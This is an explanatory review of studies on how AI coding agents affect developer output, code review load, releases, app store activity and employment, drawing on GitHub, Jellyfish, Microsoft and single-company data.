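Releases are also an imperfect measure of a developer's output. Each week, the study looks at the projects a developer had committed to in the past 12 weeks and counts how many published a release, no matter who published it. Developers who start contributing to more projects will therefore raise their count even if no project ships faster, and developers using synchronous agents contributed to 26% more projects.

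The release count can also miss real improvements. If the online shop still releases every Thursday but fixes twice as many faults each time, the number of releases stays the same. The count also leaves out the many websites and internal systems that go live without a GitHub release.

This estimate excludes most developers because they had no releases in the weeks before adoption to serve as a baseline. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 adopters. Their releases rose by 29%, while the estimates for Copilot's synchronous agent and for Codex were close to zero. Different kinds of developers choose different tools, so this is weak evidence that Claude Code is better at getting software released.

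Finally, the outcome data cover only public repositories. When Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that it identified 24% of the people using asynchronous agents. The rest used them only in private repositories. Among the people it identified, 73% of agent use was in public repositories, so the data describe these developers fairly well but omit most corporate work.

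Other data show some sign of a similar bottleneck. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites 28 million automated runs at CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code. Activity was high on branches but flat or falling on the main version of the code. Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews take longer after firms adopt agents also fits a bottleneck.

The estimated size of the effect may already be out of date. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, and the study includes nobody who adopted a tool after December 2025.

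### More apps, but not more use

Even a release has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly new apps on Google Play, the store for Android phones, had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

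They measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

More recent figures for Apple are similar. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the yearly number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimate for the first half of 2026 as about 560,000 new apps, double the number a year earlier. Downloads rose by just 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

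Demirer and colleagues argue that this rules out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited users, including by suiting them better. That goes too far. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number reaching ten ratings still rose by a third. An app that someone builds for their own family can also be useful without reaching ten ratings.

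These results also don't show that the bottleneck is in making software. People have limited time for apps, and a store's search results and recommendations have room for only a few, so thousands of good new apps could divide the same amount of attention. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a fall in quality. They had barely a year of data since agents became common, and new apps may take longer than that to find users.

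### When people or AI do more of the checking

The pass-through formula holds effort at later layers fixed. Demirer and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but they note that developers would shift their time in practice. If effort at the next layer grows by a factor E, the term (1 − θ) becomes (1 − θ)E^ρ.

Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week writing code and ten reviewing it, with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5 as before. An agent then doubles the code produced per hour of writing. If the engineer keeps the same schedule, reviewed output rises by 21%. If the engineer moves two hours from writing to reviewing, code rises by only 60%, but review effort rises by 20% and reviewed output by 34%. Moving more time than that adds almost nothing to reviewed output.

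A team can therefore gain more than the fixed-effort formula predicts, though still far less than the doubling in coding speed. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly advises companies to form smaller teams and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

The GitHub estimates already include any changes developers made to their schedules in the first 30 weeks. If developers moved time to later stages and releases still rose by only 20%, code and human effort are even harder to substitute for each other than the fitted values imply.

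The other strong assumption is that unreviewed AI output is worth nothing. In practice, teams sometimes merge changes that nobody has read, and some of them work. Let v be the average value of an unreviewed pull request relative to a reviewed one. In the earlier example, where the engineer could review 20 of the agent's 50 pull requests, merging all 50 would be worth 20 + 30v. If v = 0.5, the total is 35. But unreviewed changes can also do more harm than good. If v = −0.2, the total is 14, and the shop would have done better to merge only the 20 reviewed pull requests.

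Automated review could raise v by catching faults in changes that no person reads, and by dealing with simple problems first so that a person needs less time for each change. If the engineer could then review eight changes an hour instead of four, 40 of the 50 would count. The gain depends on how many faults the automated reviewer misses and how many false alarms the engineer has to check.

Even perfect automated review would not remove the limit on releases. With the fitted σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, unlimited code raises releases by about 9%. Unlimited finished and correctly reviewed pull requests would raise them by at most 32%, because people would still have to combine the changes into working projects and prepare the releases. The limit disappears only if AI also takes over that work, including decisions such as whether the shop should promise deliveries on 29 February.

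## Records from many firms

Most companies keep their code in private repositories, so the GitHub study covered little of their work. But companies keep records of who changed the code, who reviewed it and when each task was completed. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams, collects these records from its customers. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, used this data to measure what changes across a whole firm after it adopts AI tools.

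They have revised their paper since January 2026, and some of the results have changed a good deal. The 4 August version covers about 300 million work events from 700,000 people at 718 firms, up to March 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the 14 November version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of engineers and firms. Jellyfish checked the August manuscript only for confidential information.

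### Comparing early and late adopters

The August version combines staff records, calendars, task trackers, code systems such as GitHub, and usage data from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton can therefore follow work from the first line of code to the finished task, and see whether a firm employs more or fewer people afterwards.

Their method, *staggered difference-in-differences*, compares changes at firms that have adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that have not yet done so. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between February and August, engineers at the first firm go from writing 1,000 lines of code a month to 1,400, and those at the second go from 1,000 to 1,100. The second firm's rise is the best guess at what would have happened at the first firm without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is 300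 lines a month, or 30%.

This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a company takes to gather information, run a pilot and get approval from its lawyers and security staff, which should have little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible for many firms, but less convincing if a new head of engineering buys agents and reorganises the teams in the same quarter, because the estimate would then include the effects of both.

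The estimates are lower than the effect on an engineer who uses the tools, for two reasons. First, the data cover everyone at a firm, including people who never use an agent. If 60% of engineers use one and each of them writes 50% more code, the firm's total rises by about 30%. Second, the recorded adoption date can be too late. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, but some engineers may already have been using AI through personal accounts.

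### More code and slightly more finished work

In the August version, firms that adopted assistants (autocomplete and chat) produced 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests, though only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program that many companies use to track tasks. An issue counts as resolved once the code for it is live. They also counted *epics*, which group the issues for a whole project or feature. In the August version, neither count rose significantly, and for agents the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

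The table compares the two versions. The August figures for review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, and the November figures come from Woodruff.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
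| Finished issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November estimate for finished issues is higher than the maximum in August. The effect may have grown, since agents improved between March and August 2026 and firms had more time to learn how to use them. But the later version has 63 fewer firms, and a different sample could produce a different estimate. The 13.7% estimate is also borderline, meaning that it only just differs from zero, so it is compatible with a gain of roughly twice that size as well as with almost none.

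In the November version, about 38% of the percentage gain in pull requests carried through to finished issues, so it is out of date to say that agents produce more code but no more finished work. This share is close to the 31% that carried through to releases in the GitHub study of synchronous agents, although issues and releases are quite different units.

If each issue had become larger, firms could have been doing more work while resolving the same number of issues. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue and found no change in the average. This makes it less likely that firms were doing much more work per issue, but it doesn't show what the work was worth. Our online shop could resolve one issue by accepting deliveries on 29 February and another by adding a colour scheme that no customer ever selects, and the two would count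 equally.

### Why reviews take longer

In the August version, reviewers asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. Pull requests did not get significantly larger. Pipeline Mag concludes that the problem is the quality of the drafts rather than their number, so adding reviewers would address the wrong cause.

In the same figures, the growth in pull requests seems to add at least as much review work as the more frequent requests for changes. If every request for changes leads to exactly one more round of review, 100 pull requests used to need 113 rounds and now need 125, an increase of 11%. With 23% more pull requests as well, the total number of rounds would rise by 36%, mostly because there is more to review. Each round may also take more effort, since reviewers write more comments. The share of workers who review code rose by 14%, which would still leave each reviewer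 with about 19% more rounds than before.

Part of the delay is time spent waiting for a reviewer, which rose 59.9% in the November version. Reviews also took 58.5% longer once they had started. Both figures are larger than the 56.1% increase in total time, so the three measures probably don't cover exactly the same pull requests or stretches of time. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this person looked at the junior's work about once a week.

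The same engineer said the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like that lengthens the review queue and probably leads to more requests for changes, even if the average draft is no worse than before. The records don't show whether reviewers became stricter or the code got worse, and both may have happened.

Automated review had not reduced the review queue by March 2026. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. Most firms had tried automated review on a small part of their code, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if they used it everywhere.

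Reviewers seem to be catching faults. The November version finds no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer after firms adopt agents. Woodruff had written that most teams faced with a large amount of AI code approve it with little reading, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. If reviewers had stopped reading, approval should have become faster and bug reports more common, but neither happened at the typical firm in the sample.

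Woodruff also points out that the paper has no data on outages. A report about a misplaced button counts as much as one about a fault that stops all payments for a day, so a firm could have the same number of bug reports but much worse failures. Faults that appear only when someone next changes the code may also surface after the period the data cover.

### The model and its simulation to 2031

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change both the amount of code engineers produce and its quality when it reaches a reviewer. More code means more reviews, and worse code makes each review take longer. Either can create a bottleneck that limits how much of the gain reaches finished software.

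Firms respond by moving people's time towards review. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the total stayed the same, review took about a third of the combined time before and about half afterwards. Engineers also produce 44% more code in 22.7% less coding time, so an hour of coding now yields about 86% more lines. Agents therefore speed up coding by much more than the increase in code suggests, and engineers spend a good part of the time saved on checking the results.

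The November version also simulates the next five years. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

A simplified example shows why the gap is so large. A team of ten splits its time equally between coding and review and finishes 100 pull requests a month. The table shows what happens as the work gets faster, assuming the team can move people freely between the two tasks and must review every pull request.

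| Speed of coding | Speed of review | Pull requests finished per month |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 100 |
| Twice as fast | Unchanged | 133 |
| Ten times as fast | Unchanged | 182 |
| Instant | Unchanged | 200 |
| Four times as fast | Four times as fast | 400 |

If review stays at its old speed, the team can at most double its output, because ten people reviewing full time can handle only 200 pull requests. The limit disappears when review speeds up too. Its size depends mainly on how much time review took at the start and how many engineers can switch to it.

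Switching may be harder than the example assumes. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff infers that a firm can't increase its review capacity just by hiring, because that capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. This is probably right in the short run, but the figure only shows whom teams choose as reviewers. A newcomer could also review the code, though more slowly, and would know it better the next time.

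The 341.4% forecast also holds only if nothing else becomes the bottleneck. In the model fitted to GitHub data, even unlimited, correctly reviewed pull requests would raise releases by at most 32%. Some of this difference arises because that model counts releases, each of which can contain any number of finished issues. Still, the two models' estimates of the effect of removing the same bottleneck differ by a factor of about ten, so the 341.4% is better read as a sign of how much depends on review than as a prediction.

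The two also lead to different advice. Chen and Stratton write that if the bottleneck comes from poor quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". Woodruff thinks engineers can ease it now by generating less code, limiting the size of each change and reading their own changes before sending them for review. Woodruff mainly worries that managers will see the 341.4% figure and press for faster approvals, for example by setting a target for time to merge. Time to approval would fall whether reviewers had better tools or had stopped reading the code, and a firm might not learn which for months.

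### Effects on employment

If engineers write more code per hour, a firm could produce the same software with fewer of them. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that neither total employment nor engineering employment changed significantly after firms adopted agents. They measured a firm's total employment by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering employment by the number of people active in Jellyfish's data.

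The result for engineers is weaker than the result for total employment. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. A firm with 100 engineers could have lost ten of them because of agents without contradicting the result for engineers. Firms had also used agents for only a short time by March 2026, and many would rather not replace people who resign than dismiss anyone. Job cuts made that way take longer to show up.

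National figures show no sign of a general collapse in developer employment either. Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. This counts against the most dramatic predictions. But the total doesn't show how many developers firms would have hired without AI, and it can grow even while one group loses jobs.

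The youngest workers may be such a group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of workers up to September 2025 and found that employment had fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI, including software developers aged 22 to 25. This is compatible with Chen and Stratton's result, because a firm that hires fewer graduates and keeps more of its experienced engineers can have the same headcount. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, draw a similar distinction by asking whether firms adjust through hiring or departures, how fast, and which workers lose out. A shift from writing code to reviewing it might favour experienced engineers, since they are more likely to know the code already.

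### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Jellyfish's data cover many firms but date adoption only for each firm as a whole, whereas Microsoft could see which of its engineers used a tool and when. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of these engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as the company rolled out two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. They ended the study in April because Microsoft announced soon afterwards that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences, and engineers being moved to Copilot CLI would have looked like voluntary adopters.

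To find out who takes up an agent, the researchers looked only at Copilot CLI and left out engineers with past or present access to Claude Code, because those engineers faced a different choice. They estimated the weekly odds that an engineer who had never opened the tool would do so. Colleagues' use of the tool mattered most. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, the odds were 216% higher than when none had. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a weekly chance of 5% would become about 14%. The odds were 82% higher if an engineer's own manager used the tool, and up to 54% higher if the people they exchanged reviews with did.

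Engineers may have copied their colleagues, or teammates may have had work that suits an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers within the same division and week, which removes the effect of company-wide announcements but not of what each team was building. They advise companies to make colleagues' use of the tools visible, which would help only if engineers do copy each other to some extent.

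Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as retained if they used the tool on at least five of their first 14 days. People who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days of the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than people who had not used it, but previous Copilot users had 12% to 15% lower odds of being retained. They may have been curious about new tools but already content with the old one. Engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week before the rollout were more likely both to try the tool and to stay with it.

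Adopters were thus busier than other engineers from the start. The 24% gain in merged pull requests accounts for this, because it is relative to what adopters of either tool would otherwise have merged. The gain lasted all four months, whereas some earlier studies, which inferred AI use from traces in public code, found large gains that faded after a few months. Studies that measured AI use directly, mostly of tools inside editors, found gains from a few per cent to over 60%, so Microsoft's figure is not unusual.

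Microsoft's figure is also close to the 23% in Chen and Stratton's August version, but this is partly a coincidence, because Microsoft's describes people who chose the tool and already had other AI help, while Chen and Stratton's is an average over entire firms. Microsoft's figure also doesn't include the time that colleagues spent reviewing the additional pull requests. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the result, although the study also covers a competitor's product.

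Microsoft has to weigh the gain against the cost of the agents, which can be millions of dollars a year for a company its size. Companies pay for them by the *token*, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report in Fortune that the heaviest user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of $5 per million. Most engineers use a tiny fraction of that, but merge records can't show whether the additional pull requests are worth even that smaller cost.

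### Vendors' figures and Google's surveys

Companies that sell engineering tools publish many figures of their own, often with the good news more prominent than in academic studies. In a press release, Jellyfish, which sells its software partly as a way to prove the value of AI, quotes a manager at the job-booking service TaskRabbit who saw the number of epics resolved each month double after the company began using a coding tool called Augment. This is a before-and-after comparison at one customer. Across hundreds of Jellyfish's customers, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in epics. O'Reilly recounts a late 2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity, but they were rating a product their employer sells.

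Vendors that follow the work beyond the first draft report results closer to the academic ones. Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics, reported that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, while standard measures of delivery did not change. CircleCI's data show much the same pattern, with high activity on branches but flat activity on the main version of the code. Both companies also stand to gain from this message, since customers who believe that delivery is the bottleneck have a reason to buy tools that measure it or speed it up. The agreement is still useful because vendors with different products and data all see the gains shrink after the code is written.

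Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) team surveys technology workers about how they build and release software. Scientific American reports that in DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% said it had made them more productive. Google sells AI coding tools, and the METR trial is another reason to be careful with these self-reported results. In an interview with the software consultancy Thoughtworks, DORA's leader, Nathen Harvey, explains why results vary by comparing AI to an amplifier that makes a good band sound richer and a bad one merely louder. Harvey says teams with solid testing and good communication ship more when they add AI, while teams with a poor approval process mostly get more of the problem they already had.

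Woodruff suspects that firms which pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. If Harvey is right, such firms should get more finished work out of the same agents, which would make Jellyfish's customers a favourable sample. At a small company where nobody reviews much code, the bottleneck might not appear, because engineers would merge the additional changes as fast as agents could write them, and more faults would reach customers.

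## One company followed for 28 months

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Unlike an average across many firms, this case shows how one company got far more code through review and what changed along the way.

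The company is young, sells software to other businesses and pays for AI coding tools without capping their use. He et al. chose it because large gains should appear there if they appear anywhere, so they treat its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

### Comparing developers with their own past

He and colleagues use staggered difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did, but for individual developers instead of whole firms. They measure how each developer's monthly pull requests changed from that person's earlier months, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change. The comparison with earlier months matters because developers who adopted AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. Usage logs from Cursor and Claude Code show when each person started. Of the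 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 used one of these tools and 113 never did.

The main model works with ratios. If a developer's output grows 1.5 times after adoption while colleagues' output grows 1.2 times, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25%. In symbols:

log(y) = a + m + β₁·Adopted + β·log(1 + L)

Here y is a developer's pull requests in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m is whatever affected everyone that month. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of lines AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month. The coefficient β₁ measures the jump on first use, and β measures how the gain grows with accumulated use. A coefficient of b multiplies output by e^b.

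Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which suggests that without it their output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. But this doesn't rule out that the keenest engineers also changed how they worked in the same month they adopted AI.

### How large the gain was

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the email, a raw increase of 109%. The main estimate, which removes whatever raised everyone's output in the same month, is much lower. First use raised output by about 12%, and accumulated use brought the total gain to 46% by April 2026.

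He and colleagues conclude that the gain builds up gradually, but their model is weak evidence of that. The model uses the logarithm of accumulated lines, so the first 1,000 lines account for more than half of the gain from accumulated use, and an agent can write that many in a day. Productive developers also accumulate lines faster, so high output may cause some of the accumulated use, not only result from it.

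A separate month-by-month estimate puts the gain at 1.51 times after three months of use, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine, so most of the growth after the third month came after the sixth. Developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. For someone who started in July 2025, the ninth month was April 2026, and Anthropic had released two much stronger models by then. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations but rightly discard the results. They estimated that Opus 4.5 lowered output by 19% and Opus 4.6 raised it by 85%, but they also found a 21% drop for August 2025, a month they had picked as a test because no new model came out.

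The average gain also depends on the method. The figures in this table are averages over all the months after adoption, so they are lower than the gain reached by April 2026.

| Method | Average gain after adoption |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for the whole period after the email | 42% |
| Separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18%, not significant |
| Borusyak and colleagues' method | 14%, borderline |

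The last two methods compare adopters only with colleagues who have not yet adopted. Simpler methods also compare them with earlier adopters, and if AI is still raising those people's output, the estimate will normally be too low. The stricter methods should therefore give higher estimates, but here they give lower ones. He and colleagues explain that output rose steeply in early 2026 even among people who had not yet adopted, and that the stricter methods count this rise as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

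They consider the lower figures underestimates, which is right only if AI also caused the rise among supposed non-users. AI probably caused some of that rise, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting such people as adopters raises the 42% estimate to 51%. But if the remaining 77 worked faster for other reasons, such as the target, the lower figures are closer to the truth.

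The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The additional spending comes to roughly $45 per additional pull request. Some of that spending replaced Cursor, which the company dropped in February 2026, but the $45 doesn't include authors' and reviewers' time.

### Where the gain appeared

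AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% increase is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experienced developers on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, though, so the age of the code may not be the cause. Developers might also have moved some work to the newer projects, where agents were more useful, which would widen the gap without any change in how well agents handle old code.

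Seniority mattered less. The estimated gain was 27% for the most junior engineers and 38% to 42% for senior, staff and principal engineers, but these differences were not significant. Managers gained 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had been writing little code contribute again.

### Whether engineers gamed the target

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that Meta and Uber track engineers' AI token use in performance reviews. Anyone can easily raise that number by giving an agent pointless work. Merged pull requests are a better target, but engineers can still inflate the count by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues checked for gaming in four ways.

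The first test was whether output rose across the company soon after the email, as it should have if engineers were merely responding to pressure. The change tied to that date was only about 10%, and the larger gain began when each developer started using AI. This is good evidence against a sudden company-wide response, but weaker evidence against one that grew as the twelve-month deadline approached. The monthly adjustments do, however, remove the effect of any pressure that affected all developers equally.

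Pull requests also got larger. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Engineers could still have been splitting their work into more pull requests, because AI may write longer code. If a change that used to take 60 lines now takes 120, an engineer could split it in two and the pull requests would still average 60 lines. The number of files per pull request is stronger evidence against splitting, because splitting would usually reduce it and it did not change.

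For the third check, he and his colleagues sorted pull requests by type of work, using their titles, commit descriptions and branch names. The table shows how much each type grew for a developer with the level of AI use reached by April 2026. The multipliers come from a model without monthly adjustments, so they are higher than the main estimate of 1.46.

| Type of pull request | Per developer per month before the email | Growth |
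|---|---|---|
| New features | 5.8 | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.9 | 2.6 times |
| Maintenance, including tests and documentation | 3.5 | 1.9 times |
| Unclassified | 8.3 | 1.2 times |
| All | 21.2 | 1.8 times |

Features and fixes grew more than maintenance, so engineers did not reach the target by making lots of dependency updates and small clean-ups. But the gap between features and maintenance is small, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. The unclassified share, inferred from the figures, fell from about 39% to 26%. If clearer titles explain that whole fall, they also account for roughly a third of the growth in the three named types.

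The increase in bug fixes does not seem to come from engineers repairing their own AI-written code. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a feature, which suggests that these engineers were busier in general. The comparison does not count faults that a colleague fixed or that took longer than two weeks to surface.

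The final check was working hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain. That estimate does not include longer days, which would show up as more pull requests per day. The time between a developer's first and last recorded daily activity also grew, from 4.7 to 5.6 hours, though more pull requests will lengthen this span even if nobody works longer. Some added effort would fit with research at one US technology company, described in Scientific American, where employees took on more tasks after AI arrived.

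Together, the checks make it unlikely that engineers doubled the count simply by splitting their work. They can't show how much the extra code was worth, because the data did not include the company's issue tracker or release records.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. This was a larger increase than in output per developer because the number of developers also grew. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about 2.1 times as many pull requests per reviewer.

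Hiring did not relieve this pressure. Since output per developer rose 2.09 times, the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5 times, as did the number of reviewers. Each new engineer could review code but also opened more pull requests for others to read.

The company handled most of the increase with automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a *substantive* review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the other pull requests that people reviewed were approved without comment.

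These percentages don't show how much reviewing people still did. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer hardly changed. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the additional code was mostly either approved quickly or not read by a person.

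A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or the AI tool may already have pointed out the only problem. But a silent approval doesn't show what the reviewer checked, and it seems unlikely that every reviewer could have approved twice as many changes with the same care.

AI tools don't necessarily make the review load feel lighter either. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

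### What merge and revert rates miss

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, which is some evidence that automated review did not let much more bad code through. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 at April 2026 levels of AI use, but total pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The merge rate stayed fairly stable, drifting down from 91% to 85%, and pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others.

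The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because the company changed who decides what to merge. If reviewers become less strict, more bad changes will pass and the rate will stay high. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the code has been used. But engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when other work already depends on the faulty code.

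Both measures also miss slow or rare faults. An agent's leap-year fix that wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year would be merged, would not be reverted, and would cause no trouble for decades. Code that works but is hard to change would score as well on both measures as code that is easy to change.

He and colleagues had no incident data and say they can't rule out that quality suffered. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a gradual decline. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites figures from the vendor Faros AI covering 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. However, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, so the question is open.

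### Slower reviews behind a faster average

People examined less of the code, but the AI-written changes they did review took longer. After the email, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Their total time from first commit to merging was 22% longer, and they received about 9% more comments from people.

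The AI-written changes did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably wasn't caused by their authors redoing work. Reviewers may have needed more time to understand code that neither they nor the author had written. The changes may also have been harder in ways that line counts don't measure. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it decided which changes to label as AI-written.

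The delay seemed to go away for the company as a whole, but it persisted for pull requests that received a substantive human review. The time within which 90% of all merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For those with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received that kind of review.

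Average review time can fall even when detailed reviews take longer, if fewer pull requests get one. Suppose 40 of every 100 pull requests get a detailed review and take 60 hours each, while the other 60 take ten hours each. The average is 30 hours. If only 20 then get a detailed review, the average falls to about 23 hours, even if each of those now takes 73. A manager who watched only the average would think review had become faster.

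### Thinner review here, more thorough review elsewhere

Chen and Stratton found that reviews at hundreds of firms became slower and more thorough after agents arrived, with more comments and more requests for changes. At this company, reviews also became slower, but they became less thorough. Among the pull requests that people did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%, so the increase in changes that skipped human review doesn't fully explain the difference.

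The most likely reason is that the company could send the work to AI tools, which reviewed 84% of its pull requests. At Chen and Stratton's firms, such tools took part in only about 11% up to March 2026. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports an average of 36% for open-source projects. A firm without much automated review has to let the queue grow or approve changes with less reading.

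The company's target may also have mattered. It counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who asked for changes delayed what management wanted more of. Some other firms instead added review requirements, like the rule The Pragmatic Engineer describes that senior engineers must approve juniors' AI-assisted changes.

Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers counted comments. The study by He and colleagues left out comments by automated tools, which made up about half of all comments at the company. At Chen and Stratton's firms, AI tools wrote about 23% of review comments. If the 35% rise in comments in their August version includes those by AI tools, and there were almost none before, comments written by people rose by only about 4%. The difference in counting would not explain why requests for changes almost doubled, unless automated tools made many of those too.

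It is also possible that AI did not cause the thinner reviews. The company's review figures are a before-and-after series with no comparison group. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 repositories that began using agents, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Some of those developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, so the finding doesn't rule out AI as a cause, but it does make the company's decline in written comments weaker evidence that AI was responsible.

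Finally, the company may be further along than other firms. Its queue grew through 2025, and it began sending many pull requests through AI review and automatic approval only after that. Other firms could follow the same path as they run out of reviewers. Chen and Stratton's November version, with data up to August 2026, showed little sign of that, as reviews still took 56% longer.

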